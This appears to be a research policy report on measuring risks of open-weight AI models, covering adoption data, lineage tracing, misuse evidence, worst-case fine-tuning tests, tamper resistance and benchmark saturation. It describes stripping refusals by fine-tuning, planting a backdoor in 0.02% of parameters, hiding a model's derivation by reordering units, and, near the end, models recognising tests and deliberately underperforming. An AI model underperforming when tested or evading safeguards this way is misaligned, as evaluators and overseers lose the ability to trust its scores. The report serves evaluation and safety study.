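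Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures. They consider its selection of models and its customers too limited, and its numbers skewed towards models that people can't get through an API (a programming interface) elsewhere. Token counts also measure the volume of use rather than the number of users. One program running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions, and a developer could raise its share by offering free access.

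People who run a model on their own server sometimes leave it open to the internet, where researchers can find it. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for servers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models. They scanned the public addresses on IPv4, the older and still common internet protocol, every day from February 2025 to February 2026, except for three days of failures. They then queried each Ollama server they found for a list of its models.

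Addresses of exposed Ollama servers averaged 13,254 a day and totaled 152,137 over the year. More than a quarter of the year's addresses appeared on only one day, and half on five days or fewer. A machine can be counted again whenever its address changes, so the yearly total is a poor estimate of the number of servers. The daily figure is a better estimate, but it leaves out all laptops, servers behind firewalls and servers that use other software. It also doesn't measure the number of users. Ollama has no built-in login, so an exposed server may have no users, or strangers may be using it without its owner's knowledge.

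The most common model on these servers was SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, a 271-megabyte file. A model this small seems unlikely to pose a security threat, so the number of exposed servers alone is a poor measure of danger.

A model can also spread inside other software. A list of the programs that load a model by name would show which products a flaw in the model could affect, but little evidence of this kind is public. Such a list would miss companies' private code, and it could also overstate the model's use by including programs that load it only for testing. For example, many people use vLLM, but hardly any of them use the model that its tests download.

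The leader depends on which trace one follows.

| What is counted | Period | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Every download of about 1,500 language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, 46% |
| One download per user per day, for models of all kinds released in the period (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | lmstudio-community, a repackager, 16.4% |
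| New derived models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | Qwen, 69% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31.1% |
| Models on exposed Ollama servers (Xu and colleagues) | February 2025 to February 2026 | The "llama" family, 46% |

Lambert and Brand find that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, and downloads, derived models and tokens all show the rise of Chinese models. But a regulator has to classify individual models, and the measures give different results for those. In the second row, DeepSeek had about twice Qwen's share of downloads, 9.6% to 4.6%, even though Qwen was far ahead on Lambert and Brand's count. This may be partly because many people get Qwen through repackagers.

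### Tracing a model's descent

The "llama" label in the last row seems to describe a model's design, not its maker. Mistral's main model appeared on exposed servers more often than some of the ten most common families, but Mistral is not one of the ten, so Xu and colleagues' data probably include it under "llama". Identifying a model's origin therefore requires better evidence than a family label.

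A digital signature is enough to identify an unaltered copy of a model. The developer signs the file, and anyone can check that their copy matches. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and Nvidia recommend this in guidance from October 2026, arguing that testing a model's behaviour can't establish what the file is. But the signature stops matching after any change to the file, so it can't identify a modified descendant.

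An examiner can compare the weights instead. Training from scratch normally begins with random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design. Fine-tuning begins with the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. If A and B are the same block of weights in two models, written out as long lists of numbers, their similarity is

s = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

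which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, chance alone would rarely take s more than 0.001 from zero. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 1% of their overall size in a random direction, s is still about 0.99995. A parent and its child should therefore be easy to recognise, unless somebody has tried to hide the connection.

Hiding that one model was derived from another can be simple. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't affect the model's output, but it brings the similarity score s close to zero until the examiner works out the new order. The score also can't show which of two related models came first, or whether both were derived from a third.

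Distillation is harder to trace, because a model trained on another model's outputs doesn't inherit its weights. Comparing weights would identify DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as a relative of Qwen, but wouldn't show that it was also trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. The comparison also requires the weights of both models, and outsiders don't have a modified model's weights when a company offers it only as a service.

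Knowing a model's parent also doesn't show that the model is safe. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The altered model would almost certainly still be identified as a close relative of the original.

### What is known of misuse

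Incident reports are the only one of these measures that counts harm. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence and security think tank in September 2026, says that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Its examples include a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud, which OpenAI reported disrupting in July. In June, Anthropic had described growing use of models to write malware and steal credentials. A Tech Policy Press commentary arguing that government risk reviews should cover open-weight models also concedes that some of the most disturbing examples of AI risk came from agents using closed models.

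If most documented misuse involves closed models, criminals may prefer them because they are often more capable and need no special hardware. But misuse of open-weight models is also harder to detect, because OpenAI can watch what people do with ChatGPT, while nobody can watch a model that runs on a criminal's own computer. Suppose half of 1,000 cases of misuse involve open-weight models, and investigators document 10% of the closed cases and 1% of the open ones. They would document 50 closed cases and five open ones, so 91% of documented misuse would involve closed models. That is nearly the same as the 90% they would find if 90% of all cases involved closed models and they documented both kinds equally well.

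RUSI's observation is therefore good evidence that criminals use closed models despite the monitoring, but weak evidence of how much they use open ones. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, which shows that somebody expects demand for them. Open models also appear often in records of misuse when the output itself is discovered, as with abusive images.

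Better evidence would have to come from victims or from seized computers, where investigators can find the model even if no company was monitoring its use. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply, and to do so before criminal use of open-weight models becomes routine. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that appear after an AI system is in use. For open weights, the reports would often have to come from hosts, victims or the police, because the developer may never hear of the incident. Such a system would still miss cases where nobody can identify the model, and heavy press coverage could inflate the count by prompting several reports of the same event.

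### Evidence that comes after release

The main objection to all these figures is that they can be collected only after a release, which nobody can undo. The objection is strongest when one attacker could cause a catastrophe, because the first incident report might describe the catastrophe itself. Damage from fraud or bias builds up over months, which leaves time to respond to early signs.

Download figures could help evaluators choose which released models to test further. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric is designed to identify unusually popular models early. It divides a model's downloads after a set number of days by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. A score above 1 means the model has been downloaded more than that tenth-ranked model had been at the same age.

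Early scores can be a poor guide to which model will score higher later. MiniMax M2.1 scored 4.16 after seven days and Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64, so a regulator with time to test only one might have picked MiniMax. After 90 days, MiniMax M2.1 had fallen to 0.78 and Kimi K2.5 had risen to 9.55. Relative scores also don't show growth in total downloads. If downloads of every model doubled, the scores would stay the same.

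If testers find a dangerous ability in a popular open-weight model, they can use the model's family tree to identify its descendants, check them for the same ability, and warn the sites that distribute them. Cloud and hosting companies can also pass warnings to some of the people running the model. Ten of these companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations of exposed servers, weighted by how many days each address appeared, so a few companies could reach many server owners.

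The owners might not act, however. Xu and colleagues checked addresses that ran versions of Ollama older than the fixes for five known security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. This evidence is about the software rather than the models, but it is a bad sign for a plan that relies on people replacing a risky model with a safer version.

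Download figures can also show whether earlier forecasts were accurate. A regulator who assumed that a new model with one to five billion parameters would be downloaded as often as the tenth most popular model of that size would have predicted about 500,000 downloads in the first 30 days. DeepSeek's OCR model, which has three billion parameters, was downloaded 4.3 million times in that period. An error that large is a reason to allow a wider margin in the next forecast. Checking a forecast of harm in the same way would require incident data, which are the weakest figures available for open-weight language models.

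## Whether tests before release capture what modified models can do

A developer usually tests one version of a model before release, but the risk comes from every version that others can make out of its weights. Let s be a version's score on a test of some dangerous ability, and let V(B) be all the versions that somebody could make with a budget B of money, skill and time. Then

s(published version) ≤ max s(v), for v in V(B)

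because leaving the model as it is costs nothing. People disagree about how large the difference is and about which budget to assume. If attackers can't modify the model at all, testing the published version is enough. If they have the budget of a large company, the right-hand side may be much higher, and it is expensive to measure.

Part of the difference comes from refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) tell developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the AI safety group Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, cites evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. The gap was presumably close to zero for GLM-5.2 on the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI set, because the model refused none of them.

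The rest of the difference comes from abilities that people add with further training or better tools. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a model can become more dangerous even when nobody intends harm.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure both parts before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the published model refused unsafe requests.

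The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not train a model of this level from scratch. They first altered the model so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general ability. They then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology results were as follows.

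| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Significantly better |

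Testing only the published model can greatly understate what an altered version can do. On the written questions, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the expert level of about 20%. But on ProtocolQA, the altered model scored below the expert level of 54%, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically to find the kind of errors it tests for. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average in these tests, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

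Training the model for hacking made little difference. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and it still scored below o3. No model succeeded in the five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the published model had never refused the hacking tasks. Access to a browser rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools or giving up too early.

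Repeated attempts would raise the success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but probably not for an intruder on a live network.

They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities already available, but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

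### What the comparison leaves open

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss. If that training would have improved the rivals too, the scores overstate how much risk gpt-oss added and understate how dangerous the rivals already were. The study is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss added little risk than that it was safe.

It is harder to tell whether the altered model was close to High. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release. It noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert level on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend heavily on ProtocolQA. METR asked OpenAI to publish its criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the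 altered model came.

The review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's published account, and recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent.

METR also notes that the review did not cover groups with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. A biology start-up, for example, might extensively retrain the model for its own research and then publish the new version. The start-up would mean no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than the one OpenAI tested.

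Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The hacking result seems the most likely to become outdated, because better software around the model could prevent many of the failures they saw.

The result for gpt-oss may not apply to other models either. GLM-5.3 reportedly scored much higher than its predecessor on ExploitBench after training on cyber tasks. Z.ai may have changed much else between the two models, but the gain is a reason not to assume that specialised training adds little to hacking ability.

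Few developers report any comparable test. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025 and found tests of modified versions only for gpt-oss. Some developers may have run such tests without mentioning them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent.

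### How hard a safeguard is to undo

A developer could also try to make modification itself difficult. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard built into the weights, or

T = min c(a), over every alteration a that restores the dangerous ability

where c(a) is the cost of the alteration. Evaluators can try only some of the possible alterations, and a cheaper one may exist. The cost they report is therefore at least as high as the true minimum, whereas a capability score may be lower than the model's true ability. Both errors make a model look safer than it is.

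Researchers measure the training needed to modify a model in several units, including steps, examples and compute. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after the model has processed a batch of examples. The number of examples processed is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. Compute also depends on the length of the examples and the size of the model.

Fine-tuning a model for 1,000 steps, with 16 examples of 1,000 tokens in each step, uses 16 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters would need 6.7 × 10^17 operations, which would cost about 50 cents at Heim and Koessler's chip prices. Llama 3.1 405B would need 3.9 × 10^19 operations, which would cost about $27. A defence that lasts 1,000 of these steps would therefore cost about 58 times as much to undo on the larger model.

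Money is the most useful unit for a regulator, who can compare it with an attacker's likely budget. But a price from 2026 will be too high once chips get cheaper, and the price of chips excludes labour and data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting suitable training data is a serious obstacle.

Defences against fine-tuning perform much worse in outside tests than their developers report. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best ones last only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Many standard methods for making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge fail within dozens of steps.

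Some of this gap could come from comparing steps with examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, which is within the range that makers claim. But 30,000 examples would take almost 1,900 steps, so units alone can't explain the higher claims. A likelier reason is that makers test a defence against the few kinds of alteration they designed it to resist, while outsiders look for one that the makers missed. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge.

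Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker has at least $1 million, enough to pay for the $27 run above more than 30,000 times. Evaluators should therefore assume that attackers can remove refusals, given the defences available today.

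### Knowledge the model never learned

Filtering the training data is more promising, because fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats before training their models.

According to the later review by Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the filtered models resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filter removed many harmless documents, although Tse and colleagues report that studies of such filters found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. An attacker can still try to teach the model the missing subject, but that requires the right documents and probably more training than removing refusals does.

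The effectiveness of filtering training data seems to depend on how thoroughly a developer does it. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The filter had no visible effect, perhaps because the remaining data still gave the model a lot to learn from.

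Even a thorough filter doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This weakness matters more as models gain access to the web. In OpenAI's study, the browser and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology.

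The filter may still hinder a novice who doesn't know which documents to supply. Experts are better than other people at finding answers in their field online, and models that know a field could have the same advantage. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Until somebody runs one, evaluators should test a filtered model both with and without relevant documents and a browser.

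Filters appear to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field from the training data. Hacking is harder to filter out, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack a system as to defend one.

### Ranking models after equal training

If a test is meant to show what a model could become, it makes sense to train every model for the test before comparing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models on held-out questions.

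They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. In other words, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

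Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary test scores partly reflect how much a model has already been trained for the test. Giving every model the same extra training removes much of that difference, so the scores better reflect what they call the model's potential. One underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% after, and it closely followed the compute used in pre-training. Pre-training compute may therefore predict what a model can do after others train it further better than it predicts the model's scores at release.

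This could matter for a model like Kimi K3, which did much worse at hacking than on general benchmarks. If it did worse because it had little training in hacking, someone else could supply that training, and a test of the published version would understate the risk. If it lacks a more basic ability, further training would help less. Giving Kimi K3 and its rivals the same hacking training before testing them would help distinguish these explanations. It would also correct the uneven comparison in OpenAI's study.

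The evidence for applying this to dangerous abilities is still indirect. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks tested things like common sense, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of fine-tuning anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. OpenAI's hacking challenges might have been excluded too, since training on them hardly improved gpt-oss. A more consistent ranking also doesn't show whether even the top model is dangerous.

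Such a test would require evaluators to create the dangerous versions themselves and keep them secure. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its altered models.

### Who can make the altered version

A common reply to worst-case testing is that few attackers could do what OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues accept part of this. They write that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. They distinguish four types of user:

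- Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools that others have made.
- Skilled developers can modify a model with a single server and public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build complex systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the developer's.

Considering each type separately is a problem because one group can do the work for the others. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users then only have to download. The altered copy then becomes part of V(B) in the inequality above, even when B is small. If 50 groups are able to alter a model and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

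This answer is convincing for refusals, because copies without safeguards are already so common that a regulator can expect them for any popular model. The answer is less convincing for specialised abilities, because a criminal group that spends $1 million on training a model for attacks may prefer to keep it secret or sell access to it. METR's example of the biology start-up shows how such a model could become public anyway.

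Republishing also doesn't remove the cost of running the model. A very large model won't fit on an ordinary laptop, and a hosting company may decline to serve an altered version. But users can rent hardware, and others may compress the model to run on cheaper machines.

The budget that evaluators assume should therefore depend on the type of harm. If a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, evaluators should consider what the best-equipped plausible group could do. For fraud, where the damage grows with the number of offenders, it is more useful to know what thousands of people could do with a few hundred dollars each.

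Evaluators often leave these assumptions unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would let readers see when two studies disagree only because they assumed different attackers.

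One kind of experiment that would help settle how much worst-case testing is necessary is to give several open-weight models the same kind of training at budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. If most of the increase in dangerous ability came at $100, the shortage of skilled and wealthy attackers would offer little protection. If most of it came only at $1 million, that shortage would offer much more protection, at least until somebody published the modified model.

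Evaluators could also check old forecasts against what people actually made, by running OpenAI's 2025 tests on the best public versions of gpt-oss-120b with current tools. Casper and colleagues reported that the model had more than 3 million downloads a month, which means many people have had the chance to modify it. If no version exceeded OpenAI's worst-case scores, that would be evidence that a developer can anticipate what others will do with its model. If some did, the difference would show how large a margin to allow in the next test before release.

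## Whether scores keep their meaning over the years

A test score only works as a cutoff if it represents about the same ability a few years later. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a cutoff can become useless. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems.

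If a regulator had set a cutoff of 50% in 2025, it would have caught no models at first, but fourteen months later it would have caught all five models for which OpenAI lists a score. The regulator could not have raised the cutoff much, since a score of 97.6% already means solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

Hacking tests have also become too easy to separate the strongest models. *Section 3* of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set drawn from four hacking competitions, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them. Yet AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* adds that scores were also near the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview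 with GPT-5.5, which hid a large lead in developing exploits.

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes them. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warns that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

### What can be wrong with a score

Three other problems can look like saturation or hide it, and each needs a different check.

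| Problem | Effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Strong and very strong models get the same score | Give them a harder test |
| Leaked questions | The score is too high | Use questions that are private or newer than the model |
| Faulty questions | The score is usually too low, and 100% may be impossible | Have experts examine the questions that strong models miss |
| Wrong target | The score may be accurate but have little bearing on the harm | Compare scores with what people manage to do |

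OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, which raises the suspicion that leaks have helped its models. If they had, the models should do better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI holds back. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the others, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant.

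The evidence is more worrying for ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. When *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced the test in May, Mythos Preview did best, using 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. The flaws were already public, so OpenAI also made a new version using flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on it, compared with 78.5% on the original.

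The original test gives credit for partial progress and the new version may not, which could explain much of Sol's drop. This difference can't explain Astra's drop, because a perfect score on the original test should require complete attacks. Astra may have learned about the old flaws in training, or the new flaws may be harder. In either case, Astra's 100% on the original test overstates how well it attacks flaws it has not seen before.

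In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4, and reaching a 50% cutoff would have required solving about 81% of the sound problems. From November 2025, Epoch AI had also given models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore comes from changes to the test.

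A test that never measured the dangerous ability is harder to repair. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews three widely used biology benchmarks and finds that the questions in one, WMDP, often resemble a science quiz. Another has questions about errors in public protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Two of the three are now largely saturated. The exception is the Virology Capabilities Test, but *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on its text-only questions.

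In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with strong benchmark scores gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Harder questions of the same kind would fix saturation but would not close this gap between benchmark scores and practical help to novices.

### A common scale

Statisticians have a standard way to compare people who took different exams, and Epoch AI applies it to AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the version that Ho and colleagues describe, a model's expected score on a test is

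score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. This is a logistic function. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Suppose that two models take an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1.

| | Ability | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
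| Model A | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Model B | 5 | 99% | 73% |

The same two-unit difference in ability produces almost equal scores on the easy test and a 46-point gap on the hard test.

In practice, an analyst sees only the scores and has to work backwards with

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

If the analyst sets the difficulty of the easy test at 0, model A's 95% means an ability of about 3. Its 27% on the hard test means that its ability is one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is about 4. Suppose a model released years later takes only the hard test and scores 73%. Its ability is then about 5, and because model A took both tests, the analyst can compare the new model with an old one that took only the easy test.

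Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores. Those scores covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they set the difficulty of one older benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. The current index also uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the uncertainty in each value, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

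The links are weak where models get nearly everything right. If 1% of the questions on the easy test were faulty, model B's score would fall from 99.3% to 98.3%, and its estimated ability would fall from 5 to 4.1. On the hard test, the same share of faulty questions would lower the estimate by only 0.04. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

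An index like this lets a regulator keep a cutoff after the original tests have saturated, but the regulator would have to specify the data and method along with the cutoff. In the method of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. A rival index, described in *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, gives models different values partly because it uses different benchmarks. Equal distances on the scale also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of a point.

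An index also can't connect a value to a particular harm, because it reduces each model to one number even though models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. If hacking were the concern, a general index would give a false alarm for Kimi K3, which was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks.

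A regulator could solve the problem of uneven strengths by building a scale from hacking tests alone, as CAISI has done. CAISI's scale has the same logistic form, and the two units between models A and B would be about 350 of its points. Someone would still have to find out how much damage attackers could do with a model at a given level.

### Task length as a unit

Time horizons use a unit that is easier to understand: the time people take to do a task. Evaluators measure how long skilled people take on each task, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon.

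A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of four-hour tasks, and it can do some longer ones. Suppose its odds of success fall to a third each time the task length doubles. It would then succeed on 75% of two-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught, so a cutoff based on the 50% horizon could be too lenient.

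Time horizons also saturate. METR, which popularised the measure, added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An estimate needs enough tasks that are hard for the model, and long tasks take a lot of work to build and to time. Timing one 40-hour task takes a skilled person a full working week. Regulators could not reliably enforce a 40-hour cutoff with METR's current tasks.

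UK AISI has applied the measure to hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A horizon of 2.5 hours would take 24 months to reach 20 hours at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. The estimates cover a narrow set of tasks, and task length doesn't measure danger, since checking thousands of settings by hand might take a person a week without being difficult or harmful.

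### Models that recognise a test

A score can also change its meaning because models behave differently when someone is testing them. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Suppose that a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks, recognises 80% of them as tests, and deliberately fails a quarter of the ones it recognises. Its score is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 48%

If newer models recognise tests more often and hold back, the same score will stand for more ability each year.

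Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this trend in 15 open-weight models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test with its activity on prompts that suggested ordinary use. They used the average difference as a simple detector, called a probe, and tried it on 400 other prompts. The probes separated the two kinds of prompt better in larger models, and the improvement followed a power law. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, because they suspected those models had seen some of the test data.

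Two later studies cast doubt on the result. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used a similar method on more sizes within each family. It measured how often a probe would correctly tell apart one prompt of each kind, where guessing would score 50%. For Google's Gemma 2, this fell from 76% in the smallest model to 59% in the largest. For Qwen 2.5, it rose to 79% at 3 billion parameters, dropped to 69% at 7 billion and was 73% at 32 billion. Manek found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test prompts. The models were mostly different from those in the 2025 study, so the results show that the trend isn't universal, but they don't show that it was absent from the original families.

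In the other study, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested what the probes detect by rewriting ordinary user requests in the format of benchmark questions, such as multiple choice. A standard probe wrongly classified 94.5% of them as tests. After Devbunova trained a probe on data in which format and purpose varied separately, the error rate fell to 7.2%. The experiment used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, but the results suggest that earlier probes may have been detecting the layout of a question.

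Asking models directly avoids the problem of interpreting probes. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether 746 transcripts came from tests or real use. By the same kind of measure, the models were right between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model in each closed family did best, while the four open-weight models scored between 78% and 81%. The results depend partly on which model wrote the transcripts. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may not act differently if it does.

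These studies are good evidence that current models can recognise many tests, but weak evidence that the ability grows smoothly with size. Disguising tests better may not stop models from recognising them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, point out that nobody yet uses AI for some dangerous tasks, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

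Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's behavior by altering the internal signals linked to its awareness of being tested. Anyone with a model's weights can suppress such a signal, rerun the test and see whether the score rises, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model.

### Testing old weights again

Open weights have another advantage for measurement, because the original file never changes. Anyone who keeps a copy can test the same model in 2030 with the tools available then. A closed model may have several versions under one name, and its developer can withdraw them. Epoch AI attributes some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview to people comparing results from an early version with those from a much stronger April version.

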